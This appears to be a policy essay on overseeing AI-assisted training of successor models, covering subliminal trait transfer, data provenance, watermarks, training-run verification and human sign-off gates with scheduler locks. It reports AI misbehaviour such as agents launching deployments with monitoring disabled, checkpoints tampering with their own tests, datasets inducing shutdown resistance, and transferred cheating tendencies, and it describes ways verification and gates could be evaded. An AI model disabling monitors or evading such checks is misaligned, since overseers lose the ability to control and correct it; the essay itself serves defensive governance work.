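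A law could require a different level of human review for each kind of AI output, rather than forbidding or permitting them all. Changes to the training recipe and to the programs that assign rewards are relatively few, and each can affect the whole model, so a person could review every one. Practice problems and synthetic documents are too numerous for that, but a person could admit or reject them in batches. Grades are even more numerous, and many don't exist until the training run is under way, so the most a law could reasonably require is that a person approve the grader and regularly check samples of its work.

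### What the filter relies on

How much human checking a filter needs depends on the signal it uses in place of human judgment. Chen and colleagues rank these signals by reliability:

1. *Formal verifiers*, such as proof checkers, accept only valid results.
2. *Execution feedback*, such as running code against tests, is reliable but incomplete, since faulty code can pass.
3. *Learned judges*, such as an AI that grades essays, are limited by their own competence, and the model in training may learn to exploit their mistakes.
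4. *The model's own confidence*, or its agreement with itself, is the cheapest signal and the easiest to game.

Self-improvement has worked best with the stronger signals, although Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. In one experiment they cite, models from three providers critiqued their own work for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount they changed per round fell by 55%, and they mostly reworded their existing work. When they received a single outside check in the third round, they resumed making substantive changes. In another experiment, rewards tied to a model's confidence reinforced the mistakes it was most confident about.

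A training loop can be unstable even when its reward signal is strong. Chen and colleagues also describe a study in which a model's coding performance rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, although its rewards were verifiable.

A drafter could use the ranking to decide where filter-level approval is enough. A law might accept filter-level approval for a proof checker, require people to sample each batch that an AI judge admits, and refuse to count approval of a filter that relies only on the model's confidence. But these signals detect wrong answers, so a proof checker will accept any valid proof, regardless of what else a model might learn from the way another model wrote it.

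### Traits hidden in ordinary data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every response that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student started with the same weights as the teacher and was not told that it loved owls, but it acquired the teacher's preference for them. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student, and the effect occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

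Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) replicated the effect in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They had each teacher generate 30,000 responses and kept 10,000. One teacher was instructed to love Donald Trump. A student trained on its numbers named Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary model's numbers.

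Reading the lists would probably not have revealed the teacher's preference. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell lists by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, one of the three model families they tested showed almost none of the effect, and a few preferences became weaker instead of stronger.

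#### Dependence on a shared base model

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same internal layout learns to reproduce those numbers by shifting its own activity in the same direction, which also gives it a preference for owls. A different model represents owls in a different direction, so training on the numbers doesn't give it that preference.

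Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, confirmed the limit and extended the effect to skills. They trained a teacher to count letters in a text, then fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%. A student with a different base model stayed at about 10%, although it could reach 81% when trained on the task directly.

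Dubiński and colleagues also transmitted a tendency to cheat. Students trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58% of games, against 11% for the original model. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next number, which contain more information than the numbers alone. A tendency to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name passed through the numbers alone, but the transfer took 50 times as much data and was weaker. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much any of this matters in production.

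Subliminal learning is possible when a successor is made by further training the same base model as its predecessor, but it should be much less likely when the successor has a newly pretrained base. An inspector applying the training-input test should therefore record which base model each AI contributor came from.

#### Is it an artifact?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually disappeared when the opening instructions in the test differed from those in training. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with LoRA.

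A LessWrong forum reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, reports that the effect occurs with add-ons of every size if researchers tune the training properly, although larger add-ons need much more unique data. Frontier laboratories have far more data than the 10,000 examples typical of these experiments, so the negative results are only mildly reassuring. Rewording the data isn't a dependable remedy, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that students often acquired the trait from paraphrased data too.

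#### Filters that write nothing

An AI can transmit a trait without writing any of the training data. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) started with an existing set of paired answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. To transmit a habit of replying in Spanish, they measured how much an instruction to use Spanish raised a model's probability of giving the better answer relative to the worse one, and kept the pairs where it rose most. A student model trained on those pairs replied in Spanish, even though none of the data was in Spanish. Each pair had only a very slight effect on the student, but the effects added up over thousands of pairs.

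This method works across model families, so using a new base model does not protect against it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used it to select 25,000 pairs from 740,000 that made student models more sycophantic or more misaligned.

The researchers in these experiments chose the trait deliberately, so the results don't measure how often an ordinary quality filter has such effects by accident. But they do weaken the case for exempting a filter because people wrote everything it admits. Such a filter can have these effects even if the admitted pairs would seem harmless when read one at a time.

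### Testing a dataset before admitting it

Data can also have side effects unrelated to a teacher's hidden traits. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After deployment, the dataset turned out to have made the model less honest. To study such cases, they automatically produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. Many look like ordinary training data but make a model more likely to resist shutdown, threaten users or otherwise behave badly.

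In 63% of attempts, machine-learning researchers who read some of these datasets correctly named a behavior that the data caused, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A frontier AI model did so in 86%. Many of the model's correct answers were "resisting shutdown", a side effect of two-thirds of the datasets in the study, which makes its lead less impressive. Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets that would surprise people, so the researchers who read them would presumably do better with typical data. Still, a law that relied on people reading training examples would depend on a task that experts do badly in the hardest cases.

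People who select whole datasets could judge them better by training a small model on each one and comparing its behavior before and after. They would then see what the dataset does as well as what it contains. Small models are useful for this because 72% of Ye and colleagues' datasets had the same side effect on all five other models they tried, including one eight times larger than the original. But only 53% of the most surprising datasets did so, and some effects did not reappear when they trained the same model again. A laboratory would need to repeat the test on several models, and it would still find only the behaviors someone had thought to measure.

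## Tracing AI outputs into training data

Nobody can tell from a model's weights alone which documents, grades or settings produced them, so an inspector applying the training-input test has to find out what data a run used, how much of it came from AI, and who approved it for training. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers tended to make general, unverifiable claims about their training data, especially for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. AI systems now supply much of the material for those stages.

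### Records kept during the work

A provenance record is a log of where each training input came from, what changed it and who admitted it. It relies on two standard cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and no one knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check.

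*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system in which software hashes every dataset, program and model that enters or leaves a stage of development, and signs an entry for each change. Each entry includes the hashes of the entries it builds on, so an inspector can follow the chain back from a finished model to the raw data, and altering an old entry would break every later link.

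Suppose a laboratory's current model writes 50,000 practice questions to teach its successor to handle long documents. The record for this batch could look like this:

| Stage | What the entry contains | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Hashes of the model's weights, its instruction and the resulting file, plus the name of its base model | Nobody has changed the file since the signing |
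| Filtering | Hashes of the 50,000 questions, the filter and the 40,000 questions it kept | The inspector can run the filter again and see whether it keeps the same 40,000 |
| Admission | The hash of the 40,000 questions, a researcher's signature and a list of the questions she read | Someone with her key approved exactly this file |
| Mixing | A manifest, which lists every dataset in the run with its hash and share | The laboratory declared this batch as part of the run |
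| Training | For each step, the documents used and a hash of the new weights | The laboratory has not rewritten its account of the run |

For the training stage, *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger in which each hash depends on the one before:

h<sub>t</sub> = SHA-256(h<sub>t−1</sub>, entry<sub>t</sub>)

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, and entry<sub>t</sub> describes step t. If the laboratory gives the last hash to a regulator on the day the run ends, it can't later delete the record of the batch from step 4,000 without changing that hash. But the laboratory could have written a false entry, because the ledger doesn't prove that those documents produced those weights.

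The generation entry could also be false. *Atlas* reduces this risk by running the work inside trusted hardware, a sealed part of the processor that signs a report of the software it is running. In its tests, which used small models, record-keeping added less than 8% to training time. Spoczynski and colleagues say that support for trusted hardware on AI chips is still a problem.

The admission entry matters most for the training-input test, but it proves the least. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating signed provenance as proof of human authority. If the laboratory's agents can use the researcher's key, they can admit the batch without her. Storing the key on a physical device that she has to touch would prevent that, but she could still touch it without reading any of the questions.

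A record also doesn't cover anything that happened before its first entry. If the researcher pastes AI-written questions into a new file and registers them as her own, every later signature will be valid. The inspector could compare her file's hash with those of known AI outputs, but this finds only exact copies, because rewording a single question changes the hash.

Honest laboratories will leave things out too. Software developers have a similar problem when they list the files needed to build a program. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) notes that such lists are often wrong and cites a test that found faulty ones in 31 open-source projects. One remedy is to ignore the list and observe which files the build uses. An AI laboratory could do the same by having its storage system log every file that a training job opens.

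Laboratories may also put off writing the records. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that checks for signed claims about an item's data, code and settings before letting it into the next stage. The gate quarantines anything with insufficient evidence. They have not yet tested it, but the idea is sensible, because engineers are much more likely to complete a record if their dataset is held back until they do.

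### Watermarks that survive training

AI-written text can carry evidence of its origin even if nobody keeps a record. A language model writes one token at a time and usually has several good candidates for the next one. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a scheme in which a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which candidates are "green", and the model slightly favours those. Readers don't notice this, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. One example passage contained 28, whereas a human-written version would have contained about 9.

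A model that trains on watermarked text picks up some of this preference. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2 write 100,000 instructions with answers. They then fine-tuned the older Llama-1 on mixtures containing different shares of watermarked text. They fed the fine-tuned model watermarked text and recorded whether its top prediction for each next token was green.

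In this experiment, a quarter of all tokens were green at each position. A model that had never trained on the watermarked text should therefore predict a green token about a quarter of the time. If S of its N predictions are green, the number of standard deviations above chance is

z = (S − N/4) ÷ √(N × ¼ × ¾)

Sander and colleagues used the exact binomial distribution, which gives almost the same answer when N is large. They scored 225,000 predictions. By chance, 56,250 of these would be green on average, with a standard deviation of about 205. The probability of getting 57,126 or more by chance is only 1 in 100,000, yet that count is 25.4% of the predictions instead of 25%, a difference far too small to notice in any one passage.

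The share of watermarked data needed for that level of confidence depends on what the inspector has:

| Access to the model | Has the suspected training text | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Can see its predicted probabilities | 1% | 5% |
| Can only read its answers | 1% | 10% |

These are the smallest tested shares that worked, and no share below 1% was tested. The test is also reliable only when it excludes repeated phrases. When Sander and colleagues counted them, the test wrongly flagged models that had never seen watermarked text, with extremely high confidence. Once they excluded the repeats, the false alarm rate matched the theory.

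The trace is fairly durable. Further training on human-written text weakened the evidence from odds of about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> to 1 in 10<sup>8</sup> but did not remove it. *TextSeal* (2026) extended the finding to a student model trained on a teacher's step-by-step reasoning. But both results concern fine-tuning. If the 40,000 practice questions average 500 tokens each, they total 20 million tokens, or two millionths of a 10-trillion-token pretraining run. These experiments give no evidence that a test could detect a share that small.

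Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced that future Claude models will watermark their text to comply with European law. The scheme changes only how the model makes the random choice between likely words. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models need many examples to learn such subtle marks. But Sander and colleagues found that an earlier scheme from the same family left as strong a trace as the green list did.

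For an inspector, the larger problem is that the laboratory controls the watermark. It holds the key and runs the model, so it could generate training data with the watermark off. Anyone running an open model could do the same. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that rephrasing text with a model that doesn't watermark its output removes the mark. Code is difficult to watermark even for a cooperative laboratory, since it often has to be exact, which leaves the model few choices about what to write.

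A watermark test could also incriminate an innocent laboratory. As Claude's text spreads across the web, any model pretrained on recent web pages may pick up traces of it. A positive result wouldn't show whether the laboratory had generated the text with Claude or scraped it along with other web pages.

Using a separate watermark key for each internal source of synthetic data would help an inspector distinguish that data from AI text collected from the web. If the inspector kept the keys and found a trace of the one used for practice questions, the trace almost certainly wouldn't have come from the web, and the manifest should list those questions. The trace couldn't show whether anyone had read them, because the watermark is the same whether a researcher selected a question or never saw it.

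#### Invented facts

An inspector can also mark data by its content. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) add passages about something fictitious to the training data, then test whether the trained model can answer questions about it. They designed the passages to look ordinary enough to get through data filters, and the test requires no access to the model beyond asking it questions.

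An inspector could test whether a laboratory keeps rejected data out of training by slipping several passages about an invented town into a batch that a researcher is going to reject. If the successor model can later give the name of the town's river, the batch was used in training despite the rejection. If it can't, that is only weak evidence that the batch was excluded, because a model may not memorise a fact that appears only a few times in its training data.

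#### Marked grades

When an AI system grades a successor's attempts, none of the grader's text enters the training data, so a text watermark has nothing to mark. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li et al., 2026) puts the mark in the grades instead. The grader scored answers out of 100. If an answer was good enough and used one of two equally acceptable methods, the grader secretly added 5 points for one method and subtracted 5 for the other. Over many attempts, the model being trained came to prefer the favoured method.

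The test identified all eight models trained on marked grades and none of the 40 that weren't, but with only 40 comparison models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 7%. The test also needs a pool of similar models trained without the mark. Li and colleagues used 100 for each setting, which is feasible for small models but not for a frontier laboratory's largest ones. A developer who knew what to look for could also train most of the mark away. In the larger of the two settings, this cut the shift in the student's preferences from about 15 percentage points to 1.8.

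The method works best for catching a customer who trains a model using someone else's grader. A laboratory that grades its own models would have to embed a traceable mark in its own grades, deliberately teaching its next model a hidden preference. Drafters may not want to require that in a rule meant to limit hidden influence.

### Membership and dataset inference

Investigators can test whether a model was trained on a particular document even if the document is unmarked. Models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than similar text outside it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the original form of this test, called membership inference, in which investigators train imitations of the suspect model with and without the document and compare their outputs. Training these imitations is too expensive for large language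 models, so investigators usually rely on the suspect model's own predictions.

Methods for detecting whether a document was in a model's training data work badly. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights in which such methods did barely better than guessing. Large models train on most documents only about once, so each one leaves little trace. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that near-copies make the answer ambiguous, since a document outside the training data may overlap heavily with one inside it. The answer would be especially ambiguous for AI-written practice questions, because a model often writes the same question in several ways.

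Dataset inference pools the weak signals from many documents. Suppose that training on a question raises the model's score on it by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. If the inspector used a single question's score to guess whether the model had trained on it, she would be right about 51% of the time. But if she compares the average score for 20,000 questions in the training data with the average for 20,000 others, the standard error of the difference is √(2/20,000), or 0.01. A difference of 0.05 is then five standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

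The two sets must differ only in whether the model was trained on them. According to *Excess Separability*, much of the apparent success of membership inference came from differences in how researchers had assembled the sets. A laboratory could avoid such differences by randomly holding out half of its 40,000 questions from training and giving both halves to the inspector.

Dataset inference also requires the model's predicted probabilities and, above all, the suspected text. It can therefore test a laboratory's claim that it never used a certain batch, but it can't find a batch that nobody has disclosed.

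### Proving which data a run used

An inspector can ask the laboratory for a full account of the training run and check it for lies, instead of searching the model for traces. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) call this account a training transcript in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. It contains the training data in order, the training code and the checkpoints saved during the run.

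A dishonest laboratory might invent data that would lead to the weights it already has. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the training run's random seed from the hashes of all its documents. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one character in one document changes both.

Next, the inspector checks whether the model briefly remembers what it has just seen. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so for each document she can calculate

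memorisation = average loss on unseen documents − loss on this document

This number peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document, then fades. If the transcript lists the practice questions just before checkpoint 7 but the number doesn't peak at that checkpoint, the transcript is probably false. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original run.

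The inspector repeats suspicious stretches of the training and compares the results. They never match exactly, because chips introduce small numerical differences, so she needs a tolerance. *OVIG* (2026), a more recent method, sets this tolerance by measuring how much the differences affect the gradients, the values used to adjust the model's weights.

Choi and colleagues could detect even small amounts of declared data that the laboratory had skipped. Data that the laboratory used but didn't declare matters more for the training-input test. The memorisation check can't find documents that the inspector has never seen. Adding a large amount of undeclared data causes an unusual jump in the weights between checkpoints, but adding a modest amount in a few places would go undetected. A laboratory could also hide the jump by skipping an equal amount of declared data.

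Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, close much of this gap. Their software takes a fingerprint of the weights and data at every update. It also repeats a randomly chosen 1% of the updates to check that the declared data produce the recorded change. If a laboratory puts undeclared data into k updates, the probability that none of them is among those repeated is

0.99<sup>k</sup>

This is 99% for one update, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. In tests on models with up to 2 billion weights, the software reliably caught additions that Choi and colleagues' method missed, and slowed training by at most 19%.

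But the checking software runs on the laboratory's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the laboratory can't alter or imitate it. That is a strong assumption, because the laboratory's AI models are very good at finding flaws in software.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for that assumption. It is a mathematical proof that a computation followed stated rules, and it reveals nothing about the private data. Anyone can check the proof within seconds, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports two to four minutes for each step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving a 3,000-step run would take four to eight days. A laboratory might accept that delay for a small but important change, but it could not accept a thousandfold slowdown in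 pretraining.

All these methods check a run that the laboratory has declared. The laboratory could train the model further after the transcript ends, so the inspector should compare the hash of the last checkpoint with that of the model in use. Finding entirely secret runs is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and estimates that this is one to five years away.

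Choi and colleagues' method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because it requires the data to exist before the run starts, and in reinforcement learning the model produces its attempts during the run. Repeating updates could in principle confirm that the logged attempts and grades led to the new weights, but it wouldn't show who or what had assigned the grades.

### What can be verified for each route

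An inspector could verify a fair amount about each of the five routes by which AI output reaches a successor if the laboratory cooperates and has good logs.

| Route | What an inspector can verify | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Whether the run used the declared examples, and whether any carry a watermark whose key she holds | That people wrote the unmarked ones |
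| Training environments | Whether the run used the declared problems and tests | Who wrote them |
| Filters | Whether the recorded filter gives the recorded result, if the laboratory kept the rejected examples | That no earlier filter had already narrowed the pool |
| Reward signals | Whether the recorded grader gives similar grades to a sample of logged attempts | That the log is complete, unless she can also repeat the updates |
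| Training code and recipes | Which code and settings the run used | Whether a person or an AI devised them |

Even the middle column is optimistic for the largest models, because Training Witnesses, which has the best published results on undeclared data, tested far smaller ones. For now, an inspector at a leading laboratory would depend mainly on the laboratory's own records and could check parts of them by rerunning filters and graders.

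The right-hand column mostly concerns authorship, which better cryptography won't settle because no signature will show that a person retyped an AI's paragraph. A law could instead put the burden of proof on the laboratory by treating any input without a complete record as AI output that nobody selected. It would need an exception for ordinary web pages, perhaps limited to those that a public archive had captured before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when far less of the web came from AI.

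Changes to the training recipe are few enough that the law could require a person to review each one, whether a person or an AI proposed it.

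## Human sign-off on training runs and on putting new weights to use

Like recipe changes, starting a large training run and giving agents a new model are decisions rare enough for a person to review every one. An approval rule would cover only a handful of such decisions. Agents could still choose their own experiments and AI judges could still filter training data, but the laboratory would need approval from named people before it started a large training run or gave its agents a new model. Each point where work must wait for this approval is a sign-off gate.

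Human sign-off takes much less human time than either test. The laboratory that performed 5,000 experiments in a quarter ran 40 large ones of about 20,000 GPU-hours each, plus a final training run of 4 million GPU-hours. If every run above 10,000 GPU-hours needed approval, people would have to sign off on 41 runs a quarter, which would cover 96% of the compute, and wouldn't have to look at the other 4,960 experiments.

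### Six gates

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a federal body draw up a standard list of decisions that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if wrong. Their examples include all six gates in the table. They want companies to disclose which decisions are reserved for people, but they don't specify who should sign or what the signers should read, so the details given here are only one way to do it.

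| Gate | Who signs | What they must have seen | What record remains | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large run | The research head and a safety lead | The recipe, the data manifest and the planned tests | Hashes of the code and manifest, and the compute limit | The run doesn't start, and the team can submit a new plan |
| Scaling up a recipe | A research lead from another project and a safety lead | Results from the smaller runs, including the failures | A list of the experiments behind the request | The recipe stays at its present size |
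| Continuing from a checkpoint | The run's owner and an evaluator | Tests of that checkpoint and the history of its data | Hashes of the checkpoint and its predecessors | Training goes back to the last approved checkpoint |
| Weight promotion | A senior executive and the head of safety | Tests of the exact weights, and the permissions the agents will get | The hash of the weights, the results and the permissions | The agents keep using the old weights |
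| Weakening oversight | The head of security and a board member | What the monitor has caught, and what it would no longer cover | The old and new settings, and an end date | The monitoring stays as it is |
| Release | The chief executive and a board committee | Tests of the safeguards, and an outside review | A public report | The model stays inside the company |

The people who approve a large training run have the least evidence to judge by, because the model doesn't exist yet. They can attach conditions to their approval, such as requiring the run to stop if a checkpoint starts tampering with its own tests.

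Scaling up needs separate approval because a method may behave differently at a larger size. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its safety argument. A law could require approval whenever a run uses more than ten times the compute of the largest approved run of the same recipe. Going from 40 GPU-hours to 4,000 would need a signature, even though 4,000 is below the limit for a large run. If 1% of the agents' small experiments led to such a jump, the rule would add about 50 signatures a quarter.

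A model trained from an existing checkpoint inherits that checkpoint's flaws, and hidden traits pass most easily between models that share their starting weights. The people signing off therefore need tests of that particular checkpoint. Long runs also often crash and restart from checkpoints, so the law should exempt a restart with the same code and data from new sign-off.

A drafter could easily forget to require sign-off for weakening oversight. Epoch AI's catalogue of research tasks includes deciding which experiment to run next but not deciding whether to relax the monitoring of agents. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, so the requirement has to stop agents as well as managers from weakening oversight without approval. An approval should also expire after perhaps 30 days, so that an exception made during an outage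 doesn't become permanent.

Pistillo and colleagues also give shutting down agents or training runs as an example of a decision to reserve for people. I would not reserve this one. In an incident they describe, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. It would be safer to let software stop a run and require a person's signature only to restart it, though the laboratory would lose some computing time to false alarms.

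Signers also need someone outside the project to check the evidence they rely on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found that the report's evidence didn't establish this. The argument relied partly on a staff survey with too few participants, and the report had counted one missing answer as a "no". An executive who read only that report would have approved a correct conclusion for poor reasons. Even with good evidence, a signer may agree with whatever the agents recommend, and no one can tell from the signature whether that happened.

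The record should include refusals. If it contains only approvals, a team that gets a "no" from one executive can quietly ask another.

### Why promotion matters most

A laboratory's research agents keep running on the old weights until the laboratory puts a new model's weights to use. After that, the agents can run on the new weights to produce the training code, practice problems and grades for the next model. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, an employee of a frontier company said he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement-learning environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself.

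If a laboratory trained a new model every two months and released one every six, a rule about public release would cover only one model in three. The laboratory could already have used the other two to help build the released one.

Promotion is also a good point to refuse. The signers can test the exact weights they are asked to approve, which they can't do before a training run. If they say no, research continues with the old agents, and the laboratory can test the new model further or retrain it. Refusing to start a large run may leave thousands of chips without their planned work.

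A promotion gate would not satisfy the training-input test, however, because the signers accept or reject a whole model instead of particular inputs. The gate does limit how many times the loop can repeat, since each new generation of agents needs a signature. This helps with concerns about the pace of research, but catching inherited misalignment would depend on the tests whose results the signers read, and these may miss it.

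### What laboratories commit to

People still sign off on training runs and on putting new weights to use. Pistillo and colleagues found from public sources that senior staff, such as chief executives and chief scientists, and safety committees still make consequential go/no-go decisions. It is much less clear which decisions the companies have promised to reserve for humans however capable their agents become.

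Anthropic said in a securities filing on 2 November 2026 that it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research. It had not said which decisions. Its existing rules are in the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. The policy requires the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer to approve regular risk reports and make the final decision on any resulting development or deployment plans. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterward. They must approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies.

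These reports come out every three to six months rather than with each promotion. They must cover any model that Anthropic uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so the model may do research for weeks before the analysis appears. The August risk report does describe a review before internal deployment. The policy also makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions, but it doesn't specify whether every promotion is relevant.

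On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its policy's threshold for dramatically faster AI progress, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned in the filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond by logging all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for problems, and improving its security and alignment testing, none of which requires a person to approve anything new.

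It is also hard to tell when a company has crossed such a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one by 15 July. A drafter should therefore make the gates apply from the day the law takes effect, not from when a company crosses a threshold.

At the end of November, Anthropic paused or delayed its own work at three of the six gates. It paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put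 ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this waiting period could grow over time.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legal speed limits on self-improvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the legal waiting period would be 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Fourteen days for each of the six further generations of Claude that Häggström imagines would add up to 84 days.

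Unlike a sign-off gate, a 14-day waiting period lets the agents start using the new model on day 15 even if nobody has tested it. A law could combine the two by guaranteeing testers a minimum amount of time and still requiring a human signature before the agents can use the model.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have rules that come close to requiring human sign-off before new weights are put to use. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers important agents that the company deploys only internally. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. A model capable of fully automated AI research would need safeguards during development as well as before deployment. A committee of OpenAI's board can also delay a release. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a review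 of the safety argument before external launches once a model reaches certain capability levels. For the advanced levels of AI research ability, it also requires this review before large-scale internal deployments. Each company judges for itself whether a model has reached the level at which its rule applies.

All of these commitments are easy to change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, promised to pause development if safeguards were not ready in time. The current version, the fifth of 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company can't commit to the recommendations on its own. Competition is the main reason for this reluctance, and some outside proposals allow for it too. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes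 that companies commit to a speed limit, with an exception if they would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious rival. A law covering every laboratory in a country would reduce the need for that exception, though foreign rivals would remain.

### Locks on the cluster

If an agent can start a training run without human sign-off, the requirement works only if the agent waits for approval. A laboratory can enforce the requirement with its cluster scheduler, the software that queues jobs and assigns them to chips. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, already lets operators reject jobs that fail checks they define.

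For a large run, the check could work as follows:

1. The team submits hashes of its code, data manifest and starting weights, with a limit on GPU-hours.
2. Two people review the request and sign it, each with a physical key.
3. The scheduler recalculates the hashes and refuses the job if anything has changed or a signature is missing.
4. It stops the job when the compute reaches the approved limit.

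The servers that run the agents would make a similar check before putting new weights to use, loading only weights whose hash was on an approved list. The data for reinforcement learning don't exist when the run begins, so the people signing off on such a run would have to approve the practice problems and the grader instead.

The laboratory would need to prevent its agents from tampering with the checking software. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging "simple ways to disable monitoring", and agents that can edit the scheduler could disable this check too. A small team could run the software on separate machines that the agents have no credentials for, and require two people to approve any change to it. An inspector could periodically submit an unsigned job to confirm that the scheduler refuses it.

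Two-person approval protects against a single dishonest or careless employee, including a senior one. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt controls that bind even a company's chief executive once AI can dramatically accelerate research. The two signers should report to different managers, since a subordinate may find it hard to refuse a boss.

The United States uses both methods for nuclear weapons. Its two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon, and each person must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. Many weapons also have an electronic lock, called a permissive action link, that prevents anyone from arming them without a code, even if both people decide to break the rules.

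Such locks work only if the people who manage them use them properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force for years set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the code wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. A laboratory in a hurry might be tempted to take a similar shortcut, such as leaving both physical keys plugged into the same computer.

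### Ways around the gates

#### Splitting a run

A team could try to avoid the 10,000 GPU-hour limit by splitting a 20,000-hour run into three parts of about 6,700 hours, each continuing from the previous part's last checkpoint. The checkpoint gate should catch this, but the team might describe the second part as a restart. The law could instead apply the limit to all compute used since the last signed checkpoint. The scheduler would then stop the work halfway through the second part, when the total reached 10,000 GPU-hours.

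A laboratory could also train several models separately and then combine them, either by averaging their weights or by training one model on the others' outputs. The count should therefore include every run without human sign-off that contributed to the result. It should leave out unrelated experiments that start from the same approved model, because otherwise experiments on a popular base model would use up that model's allowance within days.

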